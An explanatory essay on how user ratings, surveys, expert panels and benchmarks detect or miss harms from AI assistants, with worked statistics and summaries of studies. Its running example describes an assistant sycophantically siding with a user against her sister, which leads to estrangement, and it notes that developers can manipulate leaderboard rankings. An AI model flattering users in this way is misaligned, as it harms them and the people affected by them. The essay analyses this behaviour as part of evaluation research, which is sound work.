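# Can user and stakeholder judgements of acceptability detect AI assistant harms that benchmarks miss?

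## What an acceptability judgement is and what detecting a harm requires

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Developers check them in two main ways. One is to run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring rule, so that models' scores can be compared. The other is to ask people. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, members of the public answer surveys, and experts or affected groups review an assistant's answers and object to what they find wrong. Some of these responses are acceptability judgements, which are verdicts on whether an assistant's behaviour, or a use of the assistant, should be allowed or tolerated. A benchmark covers only what its makers thought to include, so people's judgements might pick up harms that benchmarks miss.

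Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister over who should look after their mother. She tells an assistant her side and asks whether she is right to cut her sister off. The assistant says she is, and that she deserves people who respect her. She feels better and presses thumbs-up. No benchmark contains anything like this exchange, so benchmark scores don't reflect it. Suppose also that the answer was bad. The quarrel rested on a misunderstanding that one phone call would have cleared up, and a year later both sisters are lonelier as a result.

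The thumbs-up is direct evidence only that she liked the answer. Liking an answer, accepting a product, judging an answer acceptable and the answer being acceptable are four different things. Whether she accepts the product depends on what she does later. She might like this answer and cancel her subscription next week, or keep using an assistant that irritates her because her employer pays for it. She also did not judge whether the answer was acceptable. If someone had asked her whether an assistant should take sides in a family quarrel after hearing from only one person, she might have said no and still been glad of the comfort. If she had said yes, she could have been wrong, because judging an answer acceptable does not make it so.

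The assistant's reply may be sycophantic. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user rather than be accurate or offer useful criticism. One agreeable answer isn't enough to establish this. It would help to know whether the assistant would also have told the sister she was right if she had been the one telling the story.

### Acceptance and acceptability

Ethicists of technology distinguish social acceptance from ethical acceptability, a distinction that partly applies here and was developed mostly in work on nuclear plants, waste repositories and wind farms. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, defines social acceptance as the fact that a community accepts or merely tolerates a new technology, and ethical acceptability as a reflection on the technology that takes into account the moral issues its introduction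 raises. Researchers can measure acceptance by observing people and asking them questions, but they need an argument to establish acceptability.

Other fields use "acceptance" and "acceptability" differently. *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability* (Moesker, Pesch and Doorn, 2024) compares many examples from energy research. Innovation researchers often use "acceptance" to mean a person's measurable use of a product, and "acceptability" to mean a willingness to use it, expressed in advance. Ethicists use "acceptability" to mean how things ought to be. So a questionnaire that asks people whether they would consult an assistant about a legal problem may have "acceptability" in its title without containing an acceptability judgement in the sense used here.

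People can accept a technology that is not acceptable, and they can reject one that is. One reason they accept things they should not is that they do not know what they are accepting. Taebi retells a case from Louisiana in which a company asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they did. The company had not told them that the facility would enrich uranium, which carries radiological risks, or given them quantitative estimates of the dangers. People may also accept a burden because the compensation amounts to a bribe, or because they are in a weak position, as when a poor country agrees to take a rich country's nuclear waste. And once a technology is in place, "people accept all sorts of unwanted outcomes", according to a line from the wind-energy literature that Moesker and colleagues quote.

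Brumsen and Roeser (2004), in *Research in Ethics and Engineering*, pointed out that customers, or even society at large, may also accept a commercial product that is unacceptable from a more detached point of view. They were discussing a scheme for managing company ethics on the model of industrial quality control. They worried that a scheme which recommends ethics as a way to lower a firm's economic risks will come to follow whatever the customers accept. The same worry applies to a firm that adjusts its assistant according to thumbs-up counts.

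It is harder to show that people also reject what is harmless. Research on risk perception has found many factors that affect which risks people will accept, and van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, sorts them by whether they are ethically relevant. Whether people take on a risk voluntarily and who gets the benefits are legitimate ethical concerns, but it is arguably irrational to give any weight to how familiar, near or visible the risk is. For example, someone who objects to an assistant's correct explanation of how to take a common painkiller, only because advice from a machine is unfamiliar, would be rejecting something harmless.

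But the people who promote a technology are usually too quick to put objections in this class. In *Consigning Technology Acceptance to History. Introduction*, the historian Zimmer (2026) describes how research on "technology acceptance" treated acceptance as normal and reluctance as a deviation to be corrected. That attitude can overlook real defects, such as the one Dutch households objected to when they resisted smart electricity meters. *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design* (van de Kaa, Rezaei and colleagues, 2019) reports that the mandatory rollout had neglected ethical issues such as privacy, and that the resulting rejection delayed it by several years. A rejection therefore needs to be investigated before anyone dismisses it as a mistake.

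All this assumes a standard by which something people accept can still be unacceptable, and people don't agree on one. Van de Poel lists nine from the literature on risk, and they give different results for the two sisters. If a risk is acceptable when total benefits outweigh total risks, the woman's comfort is weighed against her sister's loss. If it is acceptable when the person exposed to it has given informed consent, the answer looks unacceptable, since nobody informed or asked the sister. If the test is whether the damage can be repaired, much depends on how bitter the break was.

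Philosophers have proposed ways of relating people's verdicts to acceptability without relying on a single moral theory. Van de Kaa and colleagues mention the option of treating acceptability as acceptance under ideal reasoning conditions, which here means roughly what the woman would have approved of had she heard her sister's side and thought calmly about it. Taebi favours wide reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls introduced and Norman Daniels developed. People using it compare their judgements about particular cases, mid-level principles and moral theories, and revise each in light of the others until they fit together as well as they can. For example, the judgement "that was a kind answer" might conflict with the principle that an adviser should hear both sides before taking one, and either could be revised. On both proposals, a person's verdict is evidence about what is acceptable,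 but further facts or argument can overturn it.

### Whose judgement, and of what

The sister is a stakeholder, meaning someone who is affected by an assistant or answerable for it, whether or not they use it. Taebi gives three reasons for including stakeholders' opinions in an ethical evaluation: people have a moral right to know about and consent to the risks others impose on them; a democracy ought to make room for different moral outlooks; and stakeholders have local knowledge that outside analysts lack. Only the third reason bears on detecting harms. The first two would justify consulting people even if their judgements never revealed a harm, so wide consultation does not show that an organisation can find harms. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, which examines three projects for turning waste water into drinking water, concludes that even an ideal participation strategy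 is not enough to ensure ethical acceptability.

An assistant's answer harms someone if it sets back their interests, for example by leaving them poorer, sicker, worse informed or more alone than a different answer would have. Harm and unacceptability don't always coincide. An honest answer that a business plan will fail may make its reader miserable for a week and still be acceptable. A reckless guess about a drug dose is unacceptable even if it turns out to be right and the patient is fine. Using acceptability judgements to learn about harms therefore requires an inference, though often a reasonable one.

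Checking that inference requires evidence other than more opinions, such as an outcome measure. An outcome measure records what happened to people after they used the assistant, for example the decisions they took, the errors they made or how well they were a year later. For the two sisters, it might record whether they are speaking to each other.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

As an invented example, suppose that users have rated 1,000 answers and that we know, independently of their ratings, that 100 of the answers were harmful and 900 harmless. A thumbs-down counts as a flag.

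| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All answers | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that a method flags, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Both figures are needed to judge a method, because one that flags every answer has a sensitivity of 100% but is useless, with a false-alarm rate of 100% too.

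Three quarters of the flags in the table are false alarms because harmless answers are so much more common, even though the method flags harmful answers at three times the rate of harmless ones. The flags are still useful, since an answer picked from the flagged ones has a 25% chance of being harmful, compared with 10% for an answer picked at random. The absence of a flag is much less informative. Of the 880 unflagged answers, 70 are harmful, which is 8%, barely below the 10% for all answers.

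If users had flagged only 10 of the harmful answers, the sensitivity and false-alarm rate would both be 10%, and a thumbs-down would give no information about harm. If they had flagged only 5, an answer with a thumbs-down would be less likely than average to be harmful. That could happen if users tend to approve of harmful answers, as the woman in the example did.

To judge whether user ratings detect harms that benchmarks miss, we also need to know how many of the missed harms the ratings catch, which overall sensitivity doesn't measure. Suppose a benchmark's scoring rule, applied to the same answers, catches 60 of the 100 harmful ones. If the 30 that users caught are all among those 60, the ratings have added nothing. If 20 of the 30 are among the 40 that the scoring rule missed, the ratings have caught half of the remaining harmful answers.

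In the table, the 100 harmful answers are already known, but identifying them is the hardest part. That requires an outcome measure or a careful independent examination of the cases, because relying on the ratings under test would mean checking them against themselves. People with different standards of acceptable risk may also disagree about which answers belong in the top row.

### Four conditions for detection

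The argument for using judgements as detectors runs roughly as follows. An assistant harms someone, a person notices and objects, and the developer or regulator reads the objection and acts. Written out, it needs four conditions to hold together:

1. Perception: the judge can perceive the harm.
2. Weighing: the judge counts it against the assistant.
3. Reporting: the judge reports that verdict without distortion.
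4. Handling: those who analyse the reports and decide on them do not lose it.

The woman who pressed thumbs-up could not perceive the harm, because she had heard only one side of the story and the damage came months after she rated the answer. Her sister was in a better position to notice, but no one showed her the conversation. The Louisiana case had both faults. The communities that nominated sites lacked the relevant facts, and Taebi also reports that the company consulted communities farther away while leaving out those very close to the proposed facilities.

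A person can recognise a harm without holding the assistant responsible for it. The woman might realise that the break was a mistake but blame herself or her sister, or decide that any friend would have said the same. She might also recognise the harm and think the comfort was worth it. Similarly, communities that take money to host a hazardous plant may fully understand the risk and have decided to live with it.

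Even if she does blame the assistant, her verdict still has to be reported in full. A thumbs-down doesn't record reasons, so an objection to bad advice looks the same as an objection to a long-winded answer. She may be too embarrassed to tell a company about a family quarrel, or the company may have asked for her rating only on the day of the conversation. In organised consultations, some people have fewer opportunities than others to take part.

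The person making a judgement has no control over how it is handled. Suppose a new version of an assistant raises the average rating, but 3% of users complain that its family advice is one-sided. An analyst who looks only at the average will report an improvement, and a manager who does see the complaints may release the new version anyway. Similarly, Taebi notes cases in which local communities opposed wind parks while the broader public endorsed the technology. An analyst who reports only the broad support leaves out the local objection, even though nobody misperceived or misreported anything.

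The 30% sensitivity in the table could have come about like this. Of the 100 harmful answers, judges perceive the harm in 60. They count it against the assistant in 45 of those, report it faithfully in 36, and the analysts preserve 30. Sensitivity is then the product of the four shares:

60/100 × 45/60 × 36/45 × 30/36 = 30/100

Even perfect analysts would raise the result only to 36%, because the other 64 cases never reached them. If any of the four shares is zero, the product is zero, so a failure at any one condition breaks the argument. Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not fix this, because users who cannot see a harm will not report it, however many of them there are. Some may still press thumbs-down on a harmful answer because it was dull, and a developer who investigates may then find the harm by luck.

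The shares depend on the harm and on who is judging. A patient may be unable to tell that an assistant has given the wrong dose, which a pharmacist would notice immediately. But the pharmacist may not realise that the answer's tone humiliated the patient.

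## How acceptability is measured and how the answers are combined

Few of the methods that developers and researchers use to collect people's judgements of AI assistants measure whether people find the assistant's behaviour acceptable. Most record whether people thought an answer was good, which of two answers they thought was better or how satisfied they were. The table lists seven common instruments.

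| Instrument | Who judges | What they see | What they answer | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | The user | Their own conversation | Was this answer good or bad? | Right after the answer |
| Side-by-side choice | A user or a paid rater | Two answers to the same message | Which is better? | Before acting on either answer |
| Rating scale | A user or a study participant | A whole conversation | How helpful, clear or satisfying was it? | At the end of the conversation |
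| Survey about a described use | Members of the public | A short description of the use | Should this exist? Would you use it? | Often before anyone has built it |
| Rating of harmful requests | Paid raters | A request, without an answer | How harmful would it be to help? | Outside any real conversation |
| Expert panel | Clinicians, lawyers or other specialists | Transcripts and a rubric | Does the answer meet a professional standard? | During testing, or later from records |
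| Workshop | People from an affected group | Demonstrations, scenarios or test items | What could go wrong, and what is missing? | Usually during design or review |

Only participants in the survey and the workshop regularly judge acceptability directly. An expert panel does so if its rubric has members judge what a competent professional could defend. Rating harmful requests comes close, but raters judge only harm.

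Thumbs ratings take one tap each, so a company with millions of users can collect huge numbers of them. It can then compare versions of the assistant by their approval rate, the share of rated conversations that received a thumbs-up. Users decide whether to rate, so the rated conversations aren't a random sample. Because a thumbs-down comes without reasons, it might mean that the assistant rightly refused to help. Users also give a thumbs-up to some conversations that harm them.

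In a side-by-side choice, raters don't have to decide what counts as a four out of five, but they can't object to both answers unless the designer adds that option. In 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tested safety summaries, a feature for recognising risks of self-harm or harm to others that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with the summaries and responses without them. This was a sensible check that the feature hadn't made ordinary conversations worse, but it doesn't show whether either version behaved acceptably when someone was in danger.

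Rating scales can separate qualities that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or any single quality score, combines. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), participants read short exchanges that they had not taken part in and rated each response on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Of the responses they rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic and 33.5% as stereotypically biased. None of the five scales measured whether an assistant ought to have given the response.

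A workshop produces a list of objections and missing cases instead of a number. Its participants can also reject the premise, for instance by saying that an assistant shouldn't hold a certain kind of conversation with a grieving person at all. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that benchmark makers ask affected communities whether the test scenarios reflect harms they experience, and classes this as one of the most laborious items on its checklist. A workshop's results also depend on whom the organisers invite, and the company in the Louisiana case left out the people living closest to the proposed plant.

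### From choices to scores

Side-by-side choices give an analyst a long list of wins and losses. To turn the list into scores, analysts commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns one number to each answer or each assistant. If A has score a and B has score b, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. A computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. With only two assistants, the answer can be worked out by hand. Suppose raters prefer A in 55% of comparisons. Rearranging the formula gives

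a − b = ln(0.55 / 0.45) = ln(1.222) ≈ 0.20

The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If B beats a third assistant, C, 55% of the time, then A leads C by 0.40 and should beat it about 60% of the time.

Developers use the same formula to train preference models, which learn from many such choices to score any answer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. The training therefore also misses whatever the raters' choices did not reflect, unless it happens to accompany something the raters liked.

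The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities. No particular score therefore marks where answers become acceptable. An assistant can top a ranking and still behave unacceptably if the other assistants are worse. Developers can also manipulate such rankings.

The same 0.20 gap in scores can also come from very different groups of raters. Every rater might lean slightly towards A and pick it 55% of the time. Or 55% of raters might always pick A while the other 45% always pick B, because A does something they can't stand.

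Overall win rates can also hide differences between topics. Suppose 3% of conversations concern family quarrels, and A wins only 10% of the comparisons there because it takes sides too readily. If it wins 56.4% of the comparisons on everything else, its overall win rate is still 55%. Even when raters notice the problem and vote against A, their votes barely change the overall win rate.

### Surveys about described uses

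In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 online participants to judge the acceptability of possible uses of AI. One hundred participants judged AI in five jobs: lawyer, elementary school teacher, IT support specialist, telemarketer and an interviewer who decides who is eligible for government support. The other 97 judged five personal health tools, ranging from medical advice before a consultation to suggestions for tastier healthy food.

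After each description, participants answered "Do you think a technology like this should be developed?" and said how confident they were. They completed one sentence giving their reason and another naming a condition that would change their mind. Then they said whether they would use the service if it existed, and how confident they were in that answer.

The researchers coded a yes as 1 and a no as −1 and reported averages, which convert easily into percentages. For the health tools as a whole, 84% of answers favoured development, compared with 59% for the jobs. Some individual uses were far from those figures:

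| Use | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition optimiser | 93% | 85% |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Medical advice | 67% | 62% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

The telemarketer and teacher cases show why asking whether people would use a service shouldn't replace asking whether it should be developed, or vice versa. Many people thought it acceptable to develop an AI telemarketer but would not use one themselves. For the AI teacher, more people would use it than thought it should be developed. Since the same 100 people answered both questions, at least five would have used an AI teacher that they thought nobody should develop. A company that treated their use as acceptance would have missed their objection.

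Mun and colleagues sorted the written reasons into two types. Cost-benefit reasons concern results, such as giving more people access to medical advice. Rule-based reasons concern whether the activity itself is right, such as one participant's insistence that "a human touch is 100% necessary" in teaching young children. Most responses gave cost-benefit reasons, including 93% of those about the nutrition optimiser and 91% of those about IT support. Rule-based reasons were most common in responses about the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%). Participants appealed to care for others more than to any other moral value, except for the lawyer and the eligibility interviewer, where they appealed most to fairness.

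People were less likely to favour development if they gave rule-based reasons and more likely if they gave cost-benefit reasons. The study doesn't show whether the reasoning led to the verdict, since someone who already dislikes the idea of an AI teacher may look for a rule against it. But the distinction affects how an objection can be checked. Researchers can measure an AI teacher's mistakes if a parent objects that it would make them, but a low error rate doesn't address the objection that children ought to learn from people.

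Judgements varied with both the use and the person judging it. The researchers ranked the health tools on five levels of risk under the European Union's AI Act, and support for development fell by about five percentage points with each step up in risk. For jobs, it fell by about four points with each step up in the education required. Participants who were not men were roughly 15 points less favourable than men, other things being equal. Frequent users of generative AI were more favourable, while people who scored higher on understanding AI ethics were less favourable. Among those who judged the jobs, people with a long experience of discrimination were also less favourable.

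The conditions under which participants would change their minds were more practical. They mentioned how well the system worked in 53.3% of cases, its effects on society in 42.3% and the way people would use it in 31.8%. People who opposed a use mentioned effects on society especially often. A benchmark could at least partly test how well a system works, but it couldn't show whether schools would use an AI teacher as an excuse to dismiss human teachers.

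OpenAI's o1-mini, a language model, sorted the reasons and conditions. On 100 responses, its agreement with labels that human annotators had settled on together ranged from moderate to nearly perfect, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A larger limitation is that participants judged descriptions of only a sentence or two. They could object to the idea of a nutrition optimiser but could not notice that a particular meal plan would encourage an eating disorder. The wording of a question can also shift the answers.

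### Rating how harmful a request is

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, asked people to judge something more specific, namely individual requests to an AI assistant. One hundred people in the United States each rated the same 150 requests on a scale from 0 to 100, producing 15,000 ratings. They had to imagine that the assistant would respond helpfully and accurately. A question about today's weather in Seattle was the example for 0, and a question about how to traffic children across borders was the example for 100. Between those points, participants followed their own values.

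Safety datasets tend to consist of clear cases that leave little to disagree about. To find disputed cases, the researchers took 5,692 requests from an existing benchmark and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each at 11 levels of harm. For guns, the versions ranged from a question about the legal steps for buying one to a demand for a smuggling guide. A search algorithm then selected 150 of the 62,612 rewritten requests, mostly from the middle levels. People's ratings tended to rise with the intended level of harm (the rank correlation was 0.59), and raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle range. One request that divided them asked which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm, a question that either a nursing student or someone in a crisis might ask.

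The ratings depended much more on the request than on who was rating it. Features of the request, such as the kind of harm and the rights at stake, accounted for about 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' traits, such as education, politics, empathy and moral outlook, accounted for only about 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to act in combination. These traits still help explain why people disagreed about the same request. People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more gave higher harm ratings, while those who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones.

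Li and colleagues argue that the 2% still represents a systematic pattern, since adding traits to their models improved the fit, and that most of the variation in their data was bound to come from the requests. They also found that some traits slightly changed the weight people gave to particular harms, such as harm to children. A rater's demographic group would therefore be a poor guide to how that person rates a given request. Knowing some of the person's other ratings helps more. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 one participant's ratings of 100 requests, its predictions for the other 50 were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 points when they gave it the whole group's average ratings instead.

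Raters also gave higher scores to requests involving danger to children, self-harm or crime, and lower scores where the harm was psychological or social. A rater might recognise that an answer could leave someone lonelier and still give that harm little weight. A developer who sets priorities by such ratings would then rank the two sisters' estrangement near the bottom. However, the participants saw only the requests. The woman's question in that example was harmless, so they could not have detected anything wrong with the assistant's response.

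### What averaging removes

Suppose 100 people rate the harm of an assistant's answer from 1 to 7. Ninety of them give it 1.5. The other ten belong to the group that the answer is about, and they give it 6. The mean is

(90 × 1.5 + 10 × 6) / 100 = 1.95

This answer's mean is 1.95, so an analyst who investigates answers with a mean above 4 will pass over it. A hundred people who all thought the answer slightly tactless could have produced the same mean. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because 10,000 raters in the same proportions would give the same mean with a smaller margin of error. If the organisers had recruited half the panel from the affected group, the mean would have been 3.75 without anyone changing their mind. The mean therefore depends on how the organisers recruited the panel, which readers of the result may not know.

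Differences between real groups are less clear-cut. Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five exchanges on gender-related subjects. The responses came from a small model without safety training, so that raters would see plenty of objectionable text. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than a difference in points on the scale.

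Yu and colleagues use these results in their review of 210 safety benchmarks. They argue that giving each test item a single label can determine whose values define harm without making that choice explicit, and that a majority vote can erase minority views and mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it. Two of the review's five authors also worked on the original study, so the review isn't an independent endorsement of it.

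The argument is arithmetically sound, but the data don't show a minority that reliably sees more harm. Black participants rated the responses' sensitivity and emotional awareness more favourably than White participants did. People within the same group also disagreed considerably. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.38 for toxicity ratings among women and 0.38 among men. Reporting an average for each group instead of one overall average would therefore still hide most of the disagreement.

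Ali and colleagues also report that raters disagreed on 85.3% of the exchanges, but they count any difference in ratings as disagreement, even a 4 and a 5. Each exchange had only about three raters, so it is often impossible to tell serious disagreement from one rater's mistake.

### Agreement within expert panels

Several groups have tested whether experts can settle such disputes in mental health, with mixed results. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them wrote ideal responses, analysed or rated the model's responses, or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses to conversations involving serious mental health situations. Depending on the category, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses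 from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable or undesirable 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by luck. Researchers often correct for luck with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, depends on how often clinicians call responses undesirable. Suppose the observed agreement is 74%. If clinicians call half of all responses undesirable, two of them would agree half the time by chance, and kappa is 0.24/0.50, or 0.48. If they call only one response in five undesirable, chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa falls to 0.06/0.32, or 0.19. OpenAI gives the raw agreement and describes the reliability as fair. The comparison between the two models is probably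 more reliable than either model's own rate of undesired responses, because a strict clinician who grades both models will mark both down.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much worse agreement. Three certified psychiatrists rated the same 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health, using a shared rubric with eight factors, each on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors. Researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum. On one factor, another measure of agreement was below zero, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict.

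The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and least about ADHD. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, by as much as 1.69 points, and in interviews each psychiatrist described a coherent way of working. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and another stressed cultural context. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might give a 2 to a response that keeps chatting with a suicidal person instead of sending them straight to emergency help. A colleague who fears that the person will stop talking might give it a 5. The mean of 3.5 matches neither view, and Jafari and colleagues call such averages "arithmetic compromises". A model trained on them might mix the two approaches.

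Three psychiatrists are enough to show that qualified people can disagree in this way, which is all the researchers claim, but not to show how common each outlook is in the profession.

Agreement was much higher in two other studies, one with expert raters and one with lay raters. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested a rubric that clinicians use to rate a chatbot's conduct as best practice, suboptimal or highly likely to cause harm. Inter-rater reliability was about 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.76 with GPT-4o added as a rater. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among non-experts who applied criteria for responding to signs of psychosis. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists had helped write those criteria.

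The questions that raters were asked may explain part of the difference. Two clinicians can easily agree on whether a chatbot gave information about suicide methods, one of the failings that the suicide-risk study recorded. They have more room to differ over how good a response was overall, because they must decide how to weigh its strengths and weaknesses. A strict rubric settles much of that in advance, but the people who wrote it may have disagreed over the same choices. Good agreement shows that raters apply a standard consistently, which they can do even when the standard overlooks a harm.

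### One label or several

There are still good reasons to reduce many judgements to one label. An assistant must either answer a request or refuse it, and a benchmark can't score models without an answer key. People who want to compare two models, or to hold a company to a promise, need a fixed standard. The psychosis researchers turned their raters' judgements into agreed labels so they could check whether a language model could grade at a larger scale.

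A majority vote also removes mistakes when most raters can recognise the harm. If each rater has a 70% chance of recognising a harmful answer, independently of the others, a majority of three raters will recognise it 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84% of the time. But when most people can't see the harm, the raters who do are usually outvoted. If each rater has only a 40% chance of recognising it, a majority of five will do so 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. For harms like that, a majority label lowers sensitivity, and adding raters lowers it further.

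Yu and colleagues, as well as Jafari and colleagues, would therefore keep disagreement on record and learn from it. Ali and colleagues tried a version of this in training. They fine-tuned language models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in different ways, and measured how far the toxicity of the models' output fell:

| How the ratings were combined | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
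| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Pick one rater | 0.146 |
| Take the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating did about 53% better than the majority vote, which the researchers take as evidence that disagreement is informative. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, even though it also leaves only one label per exchange. This may be because the majority vote's main fault is discarding how strongly people felt. Using only the unanimous cases did badly, at least partly because there were so few of them. A language model scored the toxicity, so the experiment shows which labels are better for training but not which are better for finding harms.

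Keeping disagreement in the results also produces false alarms. A rule that flags any answer to which some group gives a mean above 4 would catch the earlier answer with a mean of 1.95. But if a developer applies that rule to 20 groups, and each has an independent 5% chance of giving a harmless answer a mean above 4 through bad luck or a few eccentric ratings, the rule will flag 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of harmless answers. Small groups make this worse, since two or three people can move their average.

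A developer can reduce that problem by treating a split as a reason to investigate, not as a final judgement. It could ask the ten people who gave the answer a 6 what they saw. If they point to a slur that the other ninety didn't recognise, the answer is harmful whatever the mean. If they misread the question, the developer can dismiss the flag. This check requires the individual ratings and a way to contact the people who gave them, so it isn't possible if the developer stored only the average.

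## What benchmarks leave out

Benchmark makers decide what counts as a good answer before they test any model. This avoids the disagreements that raters and clinicians have over individual answers, but the makers can leave out a harm at any step in making the benchmark.

### How a safety benchmark is made

To measure whether assistants give safe advice about family conflict, a team must first define "safe". Suppose it chooses advice that doesn't encourage violence or threats. The team writes 500 messages from people in the middle of a quarrel, has a program check each answer against that definition, and reports the share that pass. An assistant could score 98% while telling every one of these people to cut off their relatives, because the team didn't count estrangement as a harm.

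In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers carry out these steps. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. The benchmarks cover topics from school mathematics to alignment, so the figures aren't specific to safety. The search may also have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

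Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. When measuring "harmlessness", for example, one team might count only dangerous instructions as harmful, while another might also count insults. Someone who sees only the two scores can't tell that they measure different things.

Benchmark developers then write or collect the inputs, which are a small sample of everything people might ask. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their inputs at random from a defined range, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Many teams (42.6%) reused material from earlier benchmarks, so a gap in an old test can carry over into a new one.

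The team must then choose a scoring rule. The most common one compares the model's answer with a stored correct answer, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used it for at least some items. This works for multiple-choice questions but not for a reply to a grieving person, which has no single correct version. Language models graded answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and people rated them in 13.0%.

Finally, the team averages the results. Only 16.0% of the papers used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing models. Suppose model A passes 90% of 200 items and model B passes 87%. If the two were equally safe and their results independent, chance would produce a gap of three points or more about a third of the time. The average also counts every failure equally. A would still score higher than B if A's 20 failures all concerned drug overdoses and B's 26 all concerned rude remarks.

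Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. These percentages are approximate, because when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. But reviewers would have had to miscode an implausible number of papers for the true figure behind the 16.0% to be a majority.

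### Whether a score measures what its label claims

One way to check construct validity is to compare benchmarks that carry the same label. If two tests both measure bias, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They set aside eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings or no longer separated the models, and compared the rankings from the other 48.

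Benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks often didn't. The rankings from two bias tests, or from two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, could be almost unrelated or even negatively correlated.

One item in BBQ, a widely used bias test, reads: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. A better BBQ score may therefore only mean that a new model reasons better, and companies often report no other bias score when they release a model.

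The scoring method also influenced the rankings. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings more strongly than a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement as proof that the safety tests are badly made, since "bias" may cover several things that don't correlate. Either way, someone choosing an assistant can infer little about other kinds of bias from a good score on one bias test.

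### One message from nobody in particular

Most safety benchmarks are also limited in detecting harms that arise between an assistant and a person, because they are static, assume all users are alike, and measure the assistant's words instead of how they affect the person.

A static test sends a fixed message and grades the reply. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister comes back to the assistant every evening for two months. Each reply might be kind and sensible, yet together they could lead her to stop confiding in anyone else. A test of single replies would miss this, and so would a human grader who saw only one reply. Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks with longer conversations to save computing time, so their comparison doesn't cover this kind of harm.

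Assuming a universal user means treating an answer as equally safe for everyone who might ask the question. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to get in shape for a big event. The assistant suggests a moderate calorie deficit and warns against eating less than 1,200 calories a day. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for an isolated 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

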